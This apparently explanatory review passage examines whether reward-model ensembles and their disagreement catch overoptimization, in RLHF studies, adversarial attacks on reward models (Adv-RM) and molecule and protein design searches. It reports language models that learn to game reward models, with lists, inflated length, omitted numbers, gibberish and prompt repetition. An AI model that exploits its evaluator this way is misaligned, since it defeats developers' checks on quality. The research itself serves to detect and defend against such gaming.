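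Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. When the objective was the members' average reward, the variance among their rewards rose to almost 3 times its starting value without flipped labels, and to about 2.5 times with them. When the objective also penalized variance (λ = 0.1), the variance rose to only about 1.2 times its starting value with flipped labels. So optimizing without a variance penalty increased disagreement among these members on average.

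A rise in average disagreement doesn't show how many responses a test would catch. Suppose the five members' scores for each response are independent Gaussian draws around a common value, and training raises their variance by the same factor for every response. A threshold that flags 5% of responses before training would then flag about 43% after a 2.5-fold rise, but only about 10% after a 20% rise. Disagreement would therefore flag far fewer responses if the developer had already penalized it during training.

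### Different pretraining and different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether the shared pretrained model was the problem. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also determined which part of the text collection each model read. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. Two tasks used human preferences, for summaries of Reddit posts and for an assistant's replies. The third used a model that predicts whether a news summary is consistent with the article.

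The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of about 1 percentage point or less. Their scores differed more on summaries chosen by best-of-K selection. With the largest reward models and 64 candidate summaries, the selecting model scored its chosen summaries 2.21 points above an average candidate. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. Checking against a held-out model with the same pretraining therefore revealed an overstatement of 0.25 points, less than half of the 0.53 points revealed by a separately pretrained model.

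Reinforcement learning against one reward model also lowered the correlation between reward models' rankings. The drop was largest with a weak KL penalty, and models with different pretraining agreed less than those with the same pretraining. This matches the earlier pattern for attacks on one ensemble member, in which the other members tend to disagree with the one attacked.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. In some, the members differed in pretraining, and in others only in fine-tuning. They selected each response from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The table shows, for the 3-billion-parameter members, the percentage of selected responses that a separate, larger reward model preferred to an ordinary one.

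| Objective | Members differ in | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | – | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Average | Fine-tuning only | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Average minus standard deviation | Fine-tuning only | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Lowest score | Fine-tuning only | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Average | Pretraining | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Average minus standard deviation | Pretraining | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Lowest score | Pretraining | 88.3 | 79.2 |

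Using reward models with different pretraining helped under every objective. At this size, the plain average did at least as well as penalizing disagreement in every comparison. But with the smallest reward models, the more cautious objectives did slightly better on summaries.

Reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models led to clear overoptimization. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for assistant replies as the KL penalty weakens.

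| Objective | Members differ in | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | – | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average | Fine-tuning only | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average minus standard deviation | Fine-tuning only | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Average | Pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Average minus standard deviation | Pretraining | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every objective did worse at 0.025 than at 0.05. The ensembles with different pretraining declined the least, but subtracting the standard deviation made their decline larger. Disagreement therefore fails to detect much of what goes wrong in this experiment, even when the training objective includes it.

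### Habits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the trained language models wrote. They compared training against the average of five separately pretrained reward models with training against each of the five alone, using the 770-million-parameter size. They found five habits that the ensemble did not prevent:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. The share of replies in list format rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
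- Summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied more, and the longest passage taken from the post doubled in length.
- Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter.
- It also made them leave out numbers, which gives a summary fewer ways to be wrong but makes it less informative.

The summaries' length and copying have an obvious common cause, since the human raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. The reward models extrapolated this preference far beyond the data. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. All five models were pretrained on text from the same collection, so they may have acquired the preference there.

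Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the members agreed these habits were improvements, because language models trained against individual members developed the same habits. They did not report how much the members disagreed about the resulting responses or test a threshold for flagging them, so some lists or long summaries might have been flagged. This seems more likely for lists, because only three of the members, when used alone in training, led to lists as often as the ensemble did.

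They suggest that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty near the boundary between better and worse responses, but not when responses are far from the training data. An optimizer can push responses into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. The slope on x₂ in the earlier three-member example is a simple case of this.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

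Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only reduce it. The conclusions differ partly in emphasis. Neither study found overoptimization in best-of-K selection with cautious objectives, and in both, reinforcement learning against an ensemble could overoptimize when the KL penalty was too weak. The most important remaining difference is how they measured the true quality of outputs.

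In the study by Coste and colleagues, the gold model both produced the training labels and judged the results. If it had a bias, such as overrating long answers, a reward model that learned the same bias was scored as correct. The flipped labels were random, so they gave the ensemble members no consistent wrong rule to learn. Real raters can have consistent biases, such as the preference for copied text. The design therefore leaves out one of the main reasons reward models share errors, and its results are best read as evidence about errors that differ between members.

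Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, but their main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble members. It probably shared some of the members' errors, which would make the ensembles look better than they were. The researchers therefore added a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data. By PaLM 2's judgments, further reinforcement learning made responses worse in more cases, even with the largest reward models. PaLM 2 may have had its own biases, but this result supports the researchers' concern about the first judge.

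The studies also differed in how much they searched. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps and compared results along the way. Eisenstein and colleagues ran it for 20,000 steps at each penalty, until training had roughly converged, and argue that results from partway through can understate what an objective allows. A step may not mean the same amount of training in both studies. Less searching by Coste and colleagues can't explain the best-of-K results, because they used far more candidates there.

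Reward-model size may explain why cautious objectives helped in one study and not in the other. The 44-million-parameter members probably had large individual errors, especially with a quarter of the labels flipped, and that is the kind of error a variance penalty counteracts. The other study's members were 5 to 70 times as large, and only the smallest of them benefited from caution in best-of-K.

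Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tested the ensemble objectives of Coste and colleagues using human labels. They trained four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models with different random seeds and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They also built a single reward model by making eight copies of some of its layers, training the copies together and averaging their weights. In most settings, PPO against this merged model gave higher gold scores than PPO against any of the three ensemble objectives. The gold score from PPO against the merged model still peaked and then fell, despite a KL penalty of 0.01.

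This result may not carry over to better reward models. On a test of helpful replies, a single reward model picked the response people preferred 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the ensembles did so about 55% of the time. The gold model was also trained on the same human preferences as the other reward models, so it could miss errors that came from those preferences.

### How independent are different judges?

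Using members from different companies, rather than copies with different seeds, does not guarantee independent errors. Kohli's nine language models from seven families were worth only about two independent judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites two further studies with similar findings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found substantial dependence between the errors of more than 350 models, including models with different architectures and providers. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) linked similarity between models to shared failures when one model supervises another.

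These results mostly concern fixed sets of questions and answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also tested judges on responses chosen by best-of-K. In its first audit, four reward models from three families scored up to 32 responses from each of two small language models. The four were equivalent to only 1.56 independent judges for the first language model and 1.49 for the second. Using all four instead of one reduced the overestimate of the chosen response's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 points for the first and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. The quality lost by not choosing the best response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

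The figure of 1.5 may be too low because the audit measured errors against another reward model, whose noise counts as shared error. For the first language model, the four judges' individual error variances averaged about 1.70, while the error variance of their mean score was 1.09. If noise in the reference model contributed 0.5 to each variance, the effective number of judges would be 1.20/0.59, or about 2.0.

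The choice of reference can matter even more than this. In the same work, two reference models' scores on open-ended prompts had a rank correlation of −0.21. At least one of the models must be a poor measure of quality on those prompts, so an effective number based on either would mean little.

A second audit avoided the problem by using grade-school math questions, where a program can check the answer exactly. Five reward models judged 32 candidate answers to each question, and the final test had 120 questions. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct.

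| How the judges' scores were combined | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Method that models shared biases | 9.2% |
| Plain average | 10.0% |
| Average with a disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Weights based on how errors vary together | 10.8% |

No rule was reliably better than the plain average. The disagreement penalty gained the equivalent of one problem out of 120. Using all five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the judges overrated the winner.

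The language model solved only 3% of the problems in a single attempt, and about 37% of the test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. A perfect judge would therefore have reached about 37%, far above any of the rules. Correct answers were so rare that the test was hard for the judges, and the audit could easily have missed a moderate benefit from penalizing disagreement. The audit is still useful evidence because it didn't require assuming that another model was right.

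### Using disagreement to find and repair errors

Instead of waiting for a search to exploit the reward model, a developer can look for its errors in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced a method called Adv-RM that uses disagreement to do this. It needs a target reward model, with score R₁, and a second reward model, with score R₂. The steps are:

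1. Use reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes responses with a high value of R₁ − λR₂. A response counts as a success only if R₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt.
2. Keep the responses that pass this test and for which R₁ − λR₂ is also unusually high, at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response that the target rates above average, and label the ordinary response as better.
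4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat.

The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so the search mainly selected for responses that the second model rated very low. In a test with a gold model, equal weights cut the success rate from 93% to 16%, perhaps because the search could then return good responses that one model merely rated higher than the other.

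Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large public reward models. An attack succeeded if the target reward model preferred the new response to an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is for a language model that had trained too long against the target.

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Ordinary overoptimization, human judges |
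|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

The errors differed between targets. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron favored long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model favored text without punctuation. The human results come from only about 50 responses per method, but they show that model size alone doesn't prevent such errors.

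The low figure of 24% is for a Llama judge and a target built on a Llama model. The judge missed most of the failures that people noticed in that target, but caught nearly all of those in the Skywork model. Related models may share weaknesses, or the judge may be bad at detecting gibberish in a long text.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. A language model could then train against the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before its responses got worse, but its best quality in the gold-model test improved only slightly. In that test, Adv-RM did at least as well as ensembles that used the average reward or the average minus the standard deviation. Adv-RM took about three times the computing of ordinary training, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse.

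### What the search for disagreement leaves out

Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between their disagreement score and the gold score. It was −0.70 among the responses from their search but only −0.05 among ordinary responses, where disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality. They conclude that disagreement is informative only when it is high, and that a constant penalty on it may just add noise to training.

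The second figure has a simpler partial explanation. If the disagreement score is R₁ − λR₂ with a large λ, as in the attack, it depends mostly on R₂. A strong correlation then shows that the second model gave these bad responses low scores, which is what the search selected for. It doesn't show that the spread among several models would track quality equally well on responses from ordinary training.

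The same objective explains why Adv-RM can't find errors that both models share. With λ = 10 and scores measured in standard deviations from the average, a bad response that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −2 gets an objective value of 1 + 20 = 21. A bad response that both models score at 3 gets 3 − 30 = −27, although it would do more harm in ordinary training. The search therefore moves away from shared errors, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that every reward model overrates.

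This also limits what two of their other results show. The attacks transferred little or not at all between the three large reward models, but a search that rewards disagreement tends to select errors that don't transfer. The attack failed after two rounds, but this shows only that the repaired model has few errors left that the other model can detect.

Choosing a second model with different training data would let the method catch more errors, because only one of the models has to score a response correctly. Step 3 labels a response as bad whenever the second model gives it a very low score, so these labels also need some outside checking. If that score is wrong, retraining teaches the target to reject a good response.

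## Molecule and protein searches against learned predictors

Most of the language-model experiments used another model as the final measure of quality. Searches for drugs or proteins allow a better check, because a chemist can make the proposed molecule and measure whether it works. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) lists reward hacking as a continuing risk when reinforcement learning is used to design molecules.

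### One score to optimize and two to check it

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested whether gains in a predicted score carry over to predictors that the search didn't use. Their data came from molecules tested against three proteins of medical interest, EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe the design and repeated it. For each protein, Renz and colleagues split the molecules at random into two halves with the same share of active ones, then trained three random forests. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that predict a molecule is active. The three scores were:

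- **Optimization score.** The search maximizes the score of a forest trained on the first half.
- **Model-control score.** This comes from a second forest, trained on the same half with a different random seed.
- **Data-control score.** This comes from a forest trained on the second half.

Three search algorithms ran ten times each. One mutates and recombines molecules, one retrains a text-generating network on its own best molecules, and one moves a swarm of points through a compressed map of molecules. The optimization score rose during the search, while the control scores ended lower than the optimization score on average and sometimes fell.

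The gap between the optimization and model-control scores isolates quirks of one training run, since only the seed differs, and the gap between the model-control and data-control scores isolates quirks of one half of the data. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the work, reports that the data contributed more. This is plausible because the EGFR set had only 40 active molecules, so each forest was trained on about 20. An error that all three forests share, such as one caused by a misleading laboratory test, produces no gap.

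A forest of 100 trees is itself an ensemble. If each tree votes yes or no and the score is the share voting yes, disagreement falls as the score rises above 50%. The entropy-based disagreement is 1 bit when half of the trees vote yes and 0.47 bits when 90% do. A disagreement test on the trees would therefore accept exactly the high-scoring molecules that the search selects.

Some of that agreement is luck. If half of all the trees that training might grow would call a molecule active, the share in a forest of 100 trees typically differs from 50% by about 5 percentage points. A search through many molecules can find some whose share differs by several times that much. A forest trained with a new seed has different trees, so its score doesn't repeat the lucky difference.

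### How much of the gap the search caused

Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had exploited biases of the optimized forest. Langevin and colleagues objected that the forests might disagree just as much about high-scoring molecules that nobody had optimized. They set aside 10% of the molecules before training and enlarged this set tenfold by swapping chemical groups on the molecules' rings. (They needed only the forests' scores for these variants, not their true activity.)

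On all three targets, the optimization and data-control scores differed by about 0.3 on average for the held-out molecules with the highest optimization scores. On EGFR, molecules with optimization scores of 0.5 to 0.6 had data-control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules like these would show a large gap between the two scores without exploiting anything new.

They then estimated what control scores to expect during the search. For each molecule the search produced, they drew ten control scores from held-out molecules with similar optimization scores. They pooled these draws into a range that should contain 95% of the control scores. The observed control scores did not fall below this range, so the initial disagreement could account for the whole gap.

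This test is lenient because it compares the observed curves, which are averages, with a range that describes individual molecules. If control scores usually fell between 0 and 0.4, with an average of 0.2, a search that cut the average to 0.05 would still pass. The comparison also requires held-out molecules that score as high as the optimized ones, and on EGFR none scored above 0.6.

Picking the top-scoring molecules from a held-out set is itself a best-of-K search, so their scores also tend to be too high. The reply therefore shows that the algorithms may be no worse in this respect than choosing from a list, but it doesn't make the high scores more believable.

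In a second experiment, Langevin and colleagues repeated the searches on two tasks where the forests agreed from the start. For JAK2, they doubled the number of trees to 200 and required each tree's final decision to be based on at least three training molecules. For a new target, ALDH1, they paired molecules with similar structures and split each pair between the two halves. They also started the searches from the held-out molecules instead of a random selection from a large public database. The three scores stayed close together throughout the searches.

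Adding trees reduces the random variation in each forest, so the JAK2 result makes sense. The ALDH1 result is less informative about errors because pairing made the two halves of the data nearly alike. A quirk that appears in both halves affects both forests and creates no gap between their predictions. The change of starting molecules may also have kept the searches closer to the training data, so it is hard to attribute the result to the better-matched forests alone.

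Part of the original finding still holds: a high score from one forest is poor evidence that an equally accurate forest will agree, at least with small, noisy datasets. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out that the algorithms sometimes exploit biases. Even on the two new tasks, the text-generating algorithm proposed molecules that chemists would reject as drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds, and the forests still agreed about them. This is partly a failure to specify the goal, because the forests were trained only to predict activity. Nobody made the molecules to test whether they were active.

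Renz and colleagues suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising. The control forest needs its own share of the data, which leaves less for training the model that guides the search, and its scores can't reveal how active the molecules really are. *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (Gendreau, Turk and colleagues, 2023) addressed the second problem with a simulator, a neural network whose output was defined as the truth. Predictors that did very well on ordinary tests still led the search to many molecules that the simulator rated as failures. The simulator gives an exact answer for any molecule, but its errors and patterns may not resemble those of real biology.

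### Searching for disagreement and computing the truth

Some predictions about molecules can be checked by physics calculations instead of laboratory experiments. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, worked with networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation, gives much more reliable values but takes far longer. To choose where to run DFT, the researchers searched for arrangements on which the networks disagreed, rather than arrangements with desirable predicted values.

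If x is the starting arrangement and δ a shift of its atoms, the search maximizes

exp(−Ē(x + δ)/kT) · (variance of the predicted forces at x + δ)

where Ē is the networks' average predicted energy and kT sets how much the search tolerates high energies. Without the exponential, the search could tear molecules apart, since the networks would disagree about arrangements that never occur. In the ammonia experiment, kT was 20 kcal/mol, so an arrangement with a predicted energy 20 kcal/mol higher needed 2.7 times the variance to look equally attractive. They used forces because disagreement about forces tracked the networks' errors better than disagreement about energy did.

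For ammonia, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Train five networks on different splits of 78 arrangements with known energies and forces.
2. Shift the atoms of the molecule's most stable arrangement slightly at random, then take 60 gradient steps to increase the objective. Repeat this to get 30 new arrangements.
3. Compute the true energies and forces with DFT, add them to the data and retrain.

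They trained three generations of networks, with a round of searching between generations. The table shows the effect on ammonia and on a larger system of organic molecules inside zeolites (porous minerals). The zeolite experiment used one round. A simulation counts as unstable if it produces physically impossible arrangements, such as colliding atoms.

| Measure | Before searching | After disagreement search | With other added data |
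|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia: error in the energy barrier | about 1 kcal/mol | under 0.25 kcal/mol | not comparable |
| Ammonia: stable simulations | 0% | 83% | 63% (random shifts) |
| Zeolites: unstable simulations | 20% | 3% | 8% (frames from simulations) |

The error in the predicted barrier, the energy the molecule needs to turn inside out, fell below 0.25 after a single round. In the zeolite comparison, 543 arrangements from the disagreement search improved the networks more than 4,879 from ordinary simulations. High disagreement was therefore a useful guide to where the networks needed data, even though an optimizer had produced it.

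A third system, a small flexible molecule called alanine dipeptide, gives a direct example of disagreement marking a real failure. The researchers discarded the arrangements with extremely high energies instead of training on them. After seven generations, the networks still disagreed about that region, and simulations started there were still unstable. (The reference energies in this case came from a simpler formula, not from DFT.)

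Like Adv-RM, this search can't find errors that all the networks share, because its objective is zero wherever they predict the same forces. Stability is also a weaker test than accuracy, since a simulation can avoid collisions and still give the wrong energies.

### A cautious ensemble with laboratory tests

In ordinary design searches, low disagreement is preferable, and one laboratory study built that preference into its search. Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, designed variants of GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They trained 100 convolutional networks on measurements of variants with one or two mutations, changing only the random initial weights. The networks' predictions agreed closely for variants with up to two mutations and diverged more as the number of mutations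 increased.

They searched for sequences with a high median prediction across the 100 networks and, separately, for sequences with a high 5th percentile. A design has a high 5th percentile only if about 95 of the networks give it a high prediction. If the predictions are Gaussian, the 5th percentile is the mean minus 1.64 standard deviations, so the second search penalizes disagreement with λ = 1.64.

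They also searched against single networks of several designs. For each of the eight predictors, they picked 41 varied sequences at each of six distances, from 5 to 50 mutations, and tested them by displaying the proteins on yeast cells and measuring antibody binding.

At five and ten mutations, nearly all designs from the simplest networks bound better than the natural protein. Optimizing the ensemble's median or 5th-percentile prediction produced strong binders about as reliably, while single convolutional networks did clearly worse. The median did about as well as the 5th percentile, which suggests that most of the benefit came from combining many networks rather than from penalizing disagreement.

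Success fell sharply beyond ten mutations, including for the cautious ensemble. Its best distant design had 20 mutations and bound antibodies much more weakly than the natural protein. Either the search could no longer find sequences that 95 networks rated highly, or the networks agreed on designs that didn't work. The second explanation fits the networks' shared architecture and training data. But the experiment didn't compare disagreement on working and failed designs, only success rates, so it doesn't show how many failures a disagreement threshold would have caught.

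The measurements also revealed a likely flaw in the training target. Several designs gave a stronger binding signal than the natural protein but needed about the same antibody concentration to bind. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the original training measurements partly reflected how slowly the protein releases the antibody, so the networks learned to optimize slow release instead of binding strength at equilibrium. Every network trained on those labels would share this error.

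Accuracy on unoptimized variants also poorly predicted how well a network's designs would work. A network that used the protein's structure was best at picking the top variants from 121,174 with four mutations each, yet few of its ten-mutation designs bound strongly.

### Filters the search did not optimize

Many recent protein designers optimize their designs against AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, introduced a program that designs proteins that bind a chosen target. It follows gradients through AlphaFold2, much as an image attack does through a classifier. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* (2026) explains that the program uses all five versions of AlphaFold's model for protein complexes, to avoid the biases of any one. It then filters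 the designs with AlphaFold's model for single proteins and with PyRosetta, which scores structures using an energy function.

The preprint *BindCraft* (2024) reports laboratory success rates of 10% to 100%. These are high for designed proteins, but they don't show what the filter contributed, because designs that fail a filter usually aren't tested in the laboratory. Suppose 5% of all designs would work, and a filter accepts 80% of those and 10% of the rest. About 30% of the accepted designs would then work. To measure that improvement, a laboratory would also have to test a random sample of the rejected designs.

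The filters also vary in independence. The two AlphaFold models have similar architectures and learned from overlapping sets of protein structures, so they may share errors. PyRosetta's errors are more likely to differ. *De Novo Protein Design Enables Targeting of Intractable Oncogenic Protein–Protein Interfaces* (2026) ranked BindCraft designs with the same kind of AlphaFold model that had guided their search, which is closer to best-of-K selection than to a held-out check.

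Some researchers have instead applied a newer predictor to designs that a laboratory had already tested:

- *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes a design that attached to its target in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold3, which appeared after the design work, predicted the actual structure correctly and would have rejected the design. The designs came from a generative model, not from a search against a predictor.
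- *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* (2026) scored its tested designs with another predictor, Boltz-2. Designs above 0.85 on one measure of confidence in the binding site had the highest success rate. But many designs from one method had passed other recommended checks despite an excess of alanine, a small amino acid, which the researchers think weakened binding.
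- *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* (2026) used an AlphaFold3 filter that earlier researchers had checked against tested designs for 11 targets. The filter helped to select working designs but had a high false positive rate. The tested designs came from an older method, so the rate may differ for designs from a modern search.

A design can also pass an accurate filter and still fail on a property the filter doesn't test. In *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association Revealed by De Novo SARS-CoV‑2 Binders* (2026), every design had passed a strict test of whether it would fold. One round of designs folded but bound poorly, and the next round favored binding, but its designs tended to clump together.

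Laboratory results provide ground truth that doesn't depend on another learned model. However, none of these protein studies optimized designs to make the design model and the filter agree. The cautious GB1 ensemble comes closest, but its penalty covered only networks with the same architecture and data, and no test applied a threshold to their remaining disagreement. A filter that succeeds against a search that ignored it is like the held-out model in the image transfer results, which could be useful until the attack included models like it.

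A search that never follows a filter's gradients can still find designs that the filter wrongly accepts, if it makes enough attempts. BindCraft keeps producing designs until enough of them pass or time runs out. If none of the designs for a difficult target works and the filter wrongly accepts 1% of them, the program will need about 10,000 attempts to deliver 100 accepted designs, all of which will fail in the laboratory.
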